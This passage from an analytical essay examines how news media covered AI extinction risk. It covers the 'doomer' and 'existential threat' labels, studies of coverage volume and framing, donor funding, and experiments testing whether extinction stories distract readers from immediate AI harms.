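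The pairing also left out people who thought both camps were discussing the wrong thing, such as Prospect's columnist, who wanted more attention paid to biased systems in criminal justice and welfare. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a self-declared accelerationist, treated such people as part of the opposing camp. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" he attacked "tech ethics" and "risk management" along with fears of catastrophe, although many people who work in those two fields have little interest in extinction.

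### Whether to use the label

Critics of the word "doomer" usually complain that it describes a person when the dispute is about a claim. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction can revise that figure, but "doomer" sounds like a temperament or a group identity. Opponents use the word more often than the people it describes, and it rhymes with "boomer", which people online already used to dismiss the elderly. A writer who introduces an argument as "what doomers think" tells readers how to regard it before they have heard it.

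There are also reasons to use "doomer". It is short, and nobody has agreed on a replacement. "AI safety" also covers people who work on more ordinary software faults. Yudkowsky promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", which copy editors were unlikely to adopt. "AI pessimist" would include Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who are pessimistic about AI for other reasons and scornful of the extinction argument. Some people in the AI safety community also call themselves or their friends doomers without meaning any insult. These are decent excuses for using the word in a headline, where space is scarce, but weaker ones in an article, where a reporter has room to write "researchers who think AI could cause human extinction" and say how likely each of them thinks it is.

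"Doomer" was still appearing in headlines in August 2025, when *The Atlantic* ran "The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier". A much larger burst of coverage followed in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. She called it "another doomsday AI post" and complained that Coxon gave no evidence of specific wrongdoing, but she also thought the public needed to hear from people like him.

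Critics on the right and left used the same vocabulary. In a right-wing magazine, Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, raised the suspicion that warnings about AI were an excuse for global control. On the left, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) treated the warnings as advertising, and Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointed to the harms of data centres and AI weapons. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, wrote of "AI doomerism" and a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic.

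Coxon doesn't fit the theory about profit well, because he reportedly gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. It had also become harder to use "doomer" for an outsider's eccentric belief. Anthropic's head of alignment, who was responsible for making one of the world's leading AI systems safe, publicly agreed with Coxon. The head of alignment put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is high enough to count as a doomer by the loosest definition.

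People called "doomers" now have a label for their critics too. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) uses one modelled on "climate change denier". Like "doomer", it lumps together people with different views, here those who doubt that AI could cause extinction and those who merely think other dangers are more urgent, and it treats the question as settled against them.

### Existential threat

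In everyday English, people use "existential threat" for a danger to the survival of almost anything. Dictionary.com's *existential threat* traces the phrase to the 1960s–80s, probably to fear of nuclear war, and says it spread quickly in the 1990s and 2000s. By 2019 it was so common that the site chose "existential" as its word of the year. Its examples from that autumn include a Vox headline about the threat to *Roe v. Wade*, the American court ruling on abortion, and a post by *The Economist* about the threat to China's Communist Party. Mark Zuckerberg used "existential" about a plan to break up Facebook. The word also has an older philosophical sense, concerning the meaning of a person's life. Nerlich quotes Andy Martin, who joked in *The Independent* in January 2022 that the word had gone "from nervous breakdown to social collapse".

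In Bostrom's technical sense, an "existential risk" is always a risk to humanity, so specialists can use the term without saying what is at risk. Newspaper readers who know only the everyday sense need to be told what might cease to exist.

The everyday sense of "existential threat" was clear during the actors' strike of July 2023, when the union SAG-AFTRA called AI "an existential threat to creative professions". Because the union named the professions it was worried about, readers were unlikely to mistake the phrase for a prediction of human extinction, even though the extinction statement was only six weeks old. *Why Actors Are Going on Strike* (Zornosa, 2023) explains that performers wanted control over the use of their likenesses and payment when companies trained AI on their work. The union's president, Fran Drescher, warned that they might be "replaced by machines".

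"Existential threat" was more ambiguous in stories about democracy. Joe Biden had called Donald Trump an existential threat to American values in 2019, and by the same usage anything that might end democracy is an existential threat to it. But Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, used "existential" in its technical sense when she spoke to *The Times* about the extinction statement. She said AI "can create huge destruction short of existential risk", in remarks preserved by Tomorrow's Papers, and considered the erosion of democracy a more pressing issue that some chief executives would rather not face. A headline about AI's "existential threat to democracy" would have described her worry accurately, but with the word she had used for the risk of extinction.

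The full title of the *Scientific American* essay, "AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think", depends on the ambiguity of "existential". The writer, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, uses the word in its philosophical sense, arguing that people who let algorithms decide whom to hire or what to watch will get worse at making judgments because they will have less practice. The writer also expects recommendation systems to leave less to chance, and students who stop writing essays to lose a way of learning to think. The writer concludes that humanity will survive these changes but that its way of living will be poorer.

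The first half of the title would be misleading on its own, but the rest contains a warning, and the subtitle explains the intended sense. A subtler problem is the essay's contrast between philosophical and apocalyptic risk. The writer closes with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper", and Bostrom had used "bangs" and "whimpers" in 2002 to name kinds of existential disaster. If the loss of human judgment were permanent and severe enough, it could count as one of Bostrom's whimpers. The losses in the essay probably fall well short of that, but the difference is one of degree.

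None of these writers misused the phrase, whose everyday sense has been in general use for decades. But a headline is unclear when it uses "existential" without naming what is threatened. The first sentence of Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, describes the threat as one "to humanity". In June 2023 *The Times* ran the headline "US will join Sunak summit to rein in 'existential' AI risk". The quotation marks show that the word is someone else's, but the headline leaves out what is at risk. Readers that summer could have taken it to mean jobs, democracy or the human race, and would have expected a different summit in each case. These risks call for different measures. Actors, for example, can protect their work with a contract, whereas people who fear extinction want limits on which systems anyone may build.

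Inside an article, the surrounding sentences usually make clear what an "existential threat" is a threat to. The National mentioned "existential threats" without saying what was threatened, but only after reporting the extinction statement. In July, Fortune (2023) quoted Nick Clegg of Meta as saying that many warnings of "existential threats" concerned models that did not yet exist. He went on to describe superintelligent machines that could think for themselves.

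Even a careful writer can let the meaning of "existential" shift. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the introduction begins with a "potentially existential threat to humanity". A few paragraphs later, it suggests that because experts are debating the threat, AI is at least "an existential question", and that journalists may have to get used to covering it as one. By then the word describes a kind of story, whether or not anyone's survival is at stake, and is no longer part of a claim that could be true or false.

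## What studies of the coverage and of its readers found

Content analyses are a better guide to the coverage as a whole than famous headlines, because they count everything in a defined sample, while people tend to remember only the striking headlines. None of the main analyses counted extinction stories for the spring of 2023 alone, so any estimate of their share of coverage has to come from studies that measured something broader.

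### Danger before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues made the best comparison of coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, the *Daily Mail*, Fox News and *The Times of India*, dated from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months either side of the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it.

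A computer program labelled the kind of situation described in each of the 49,120 sentences about AI. If a sentence described a warning, for example, the program also labelled who gave the warning and what it concerned. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, a modest increase compared with the sixfold growth in the number of articles. By these figures, articles with danger language went from about 50 a month to about 380, mostly because there were more articles about AI of every kind.

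The danger sentences changed more. Two coders read 400 of them, half from before ChatGPT and half from after, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither. One coder found AI to be the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Most of the shift came from specific harms, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. The rest came largely from vague threats, which roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other. This vague group could include both sentences about extinction and passing mentions of "AI risks".

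Some of the change may reflect a shift in which outlets were covering AI. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample were published before ChatGPT's release, so the later months include a lot of material from outlets that had barely covered AI before. The sample also leaves out *The New York Times* and other paywalled papers.

In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British newspaper headlines about AI from January to May 2023 by theme. The monthly number of headlines grew from 38 to 195. The largest theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines (37%). Another 26% explained what AI was or reported a new product, and 13% described something useful that AI could do.

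That 37% includes headlines that were not about extinction. The theme covers Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", but also the *Daily Mail*'s "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Nearly half of the headlines in *The Times* fell under it, compared with 29% in the tabloid *Daily Mail*, though the *Mail* supplied only about thirty headlines. Roe and Perkins found little difference between left-leaning and right-leaning papers.

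Roe and Perkins also call the coverage sensationalised, partly because they think it is inaccurate to describe the risk as imminent destruction. Counting headlines can't settle whether they are right about the risk. If Hinton or Musk gives a frightening warning, a frightening headline may report it accurately. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting on 30 May, the day the extinction statement came out, and Ryazanov and colleagues stopped a day later, so both studies miss nearly all the coverage of the statement.

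### How much of it was about extinction

The only count with a category close to extinction is in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers English-language articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into categories. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 7.24% mentioned an existential risk, 50.6% mentioned societal risks (mainly economic damage and political deception), and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. An article could count in more than one category.

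That makes about 1,180 articles mentioning an existential risk, or less than 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI from which the harms came. The category is also wider than extinction, as it includes loss of control over AI leading to war, "cyber conflicts" or the use of nuclear weapons, which many people might survive. But 7.24% is an average over almost three years, and the share could have been much higher in May and June 2023.

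Allaham and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's choices with those of human coders on 1,060 summaries and found that it had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. Errors at that rate matter little for a category that covers half the articles, but they could make the 7% figure for existential risk noticeably too high or too low. Even so, existential risk would have to be nearly twice as common as counted to match privacy (13.6% of articles), and more than three times as common to match economic damage (25.3%).

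Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles compared with 6.8%. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), suggests that the content differed too. When right-leaning American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. The follow-up uses the same news database and years, so it adds detail but little independent confirmation.

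Later work is compatible with extinction risk making up a small share of coverage, though little of it tests 2023 directly. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and words such as "superintelligence" were almost absent. The study is a useful baseline for the paywalled papers that the larger counts mostly leave out, but its sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release.

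The study of three newspapers summarised by the University of Manchester includes the spring of 2023. Reporters often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, which indicates that existential fears were a familiar part of the coverage, but not how large a part. João Magalhães, one of the study's two authors, argues that journalists served the technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), based on 12,924 articles from 12 outlets, reports a "cautionary bias" in North American news. Caution is much broader than fear of extinction and would include, for example, a story about biased hiring software.

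### Few stories, many readers

Extinction could account for a small share of articles and still be what people remember about the coverage, because a content analysis usually counts a magazine cover story and a short item about a software update as one article each. *The New York Times* put Hinton's departure on its front page and *TIME* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, but such a count doesn't reflect that prominence.

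Readers also seem to have sought these stories out. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the hostile definition of "doomer" in April 2023, collected some figures in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* wrote in a since-deleted tweet that his article on the worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases. The headline of the worst-case article quoted Yudkowsky, "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." The investor Ian Hogarth said that his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared.

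All of this is second-hand and comes from people describing their own work. The *Guardian* figure is the more informative because it compares two articles by one writer in one newspaper. If the same ratio held generally, stories that included an existential risk would have made up about 7% of the articles on AI's harms but more than a quarter of the reading. One pair of articles can't establish that ratio, but even if it were much smaller, counting articles would understate how much of this coverage readers saw.

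The journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed were not surprised. Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* told her that people pay more attention to threats than to good news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, justified negative stories by saying that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account. Commercial pressure probably also contributed. Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, told the Columbia Journalism Review in May 2023 that falling advertising revenue and shrinking newsrooms had pushed publishers to chase web traffic by covering every angle, including sensational ones.

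### Who pays for the warnings

Weiss-Blatt's main complaint is that the press rarely mentioned the donors she holds responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. Freethink's article names three: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. Weiss-Blatt traces the campaign about extinction to two overlapping movements. Rationalists, many of whom met through Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, try to improve how they reason. Effective altruists try to work out where money does the most good, and some concluded that even a small chance of extinction justified spending a great deal to reduce it.

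She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. This is reasonable, especially for the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute had received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, and readers told only that a nonprofit wants a moratorium would probably want to know that. The complaint applies less to Hinton, who earned his living from universities and Google. Funding is also better evidence of how an idea became organised than of whether it is true. Donors may have paid for work on extinction because the argument had already convinced them.

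Weiss-Blatt concedes that some leading AI journalists write about the movements, and in the summer of 2023 *The Washington Post* ran a sceptical article on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". A defender of the press could add that money on the other side influenced more of the coverage. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that reporting on chatbots "tends to be led by what the companies say".

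Vicsek and colleagues found that, among the articles they studied from before ChatGPT, 71% were mainly positive when every source cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% when no source did. The sources need not have caused the whole difference, since reporters may also choose such sources when they already plan a favourable story. But the difference is large enough that a rule about disclosing interests should cover the people selling AI as well as the people warning about it.

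### The distraction hypothesis

A more serious charge against the coverage is that it did harm even when it was accurate, because talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. This claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, is older than the 2023 coverage. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, already thought that vivid stories about superintelligence might crowd out pressing current issues. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

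The hypothesis that warnings of extinction distract from AI's immediate harms could be about readers, who might worry less about discrimination after reading about extinction. It could also be about editors with limited space, or politicians with limited time. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the version about readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were all American, and those in the second were half American and half British. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

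One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was in the next ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

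The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the results for those ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look like real effects by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

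| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

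Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction to the one the hypothesis predicts, although only one of those six is significant. If anything, reading about extinction may make people slightly more worried about AI in general. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce this fall, but none of its participants were British, and they rated every statement, whereas participants in the second rated only one from each category. A small distracting effect in Britain therefore remains possible.

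The paper's title is firmer than its text, where Hoes and Gilardi say they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. This is good evidence that a year of alarming headlines had not left the public preoccupied with extinction. But participants rated the impact of existential risks only about as high as that of immediate harms, which is hard to explain if they were imagining the end of humanity. Perhaps they didn't take the scenario literally, or perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room to rate extinction above a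 serious but ordinary harm.

Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following the news for months. By 2024 everyone in the experiments, including the control group, had lived through the coverage of 2023. The experiments measured the effect of a few more headlines, and any earlier distraction would have affected all the groups alike. They measured opinions immediately after people read the headlines, so they can't show how long the effects lasted.

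Rating scales have another weakness as a test of distraction: people can rate every risk highly, but they have limited attention to divide among them. Someone can give discrimination nine out of ten and still spend the evening reading about killer machines. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks and to sign a petition, but their published test of the hypothesis relies on the ratings.

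The findings about readers don't show whether extinction stories distracted editors or politicians. The counts by Ryazanov and colleagues offer a little evidence that editors weren't distracted, since reporting on specific harms such as fraud increased in the same months as the vague warnings. But coverage of AI was growing so fast that both could increase together, and editors might have given specific harms even more space without the extinction stories. A minister who spends a week on a summit about extinction has a week less for other AI policy, whatever voters think, and an experiment on newspaper readers can't show what that minister would otherwise have done.

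### Which warnings move people

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages on the risks of AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. From these choices, the researchers could rank the themes by their power to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

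Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It ranked slightly higher, fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers are campaigners who want stronger regulation of AI, and two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They take extinction seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see the theme fail. But they were already arguing for messages about everyday harms. Three messages about extinction are also a small sample, and a single badly received message can pull down a theme's average, as one about AI as a therapist did for mental health.

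Trippenbach and colleagues also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter and the extinction statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but many of them apparently do little about it.

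This need not conflict with *The Guardian*'s readership figures. An article can hold readers' attention without telling them what to do, and most of the extinction coverage in 2023 offered no remedy an ordinary person could act on. Trippenbach and colleagues prefer a psychological explanation, that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. Their test did not examine these causes, and one result fits the first badly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind but did better than messages about extinction.
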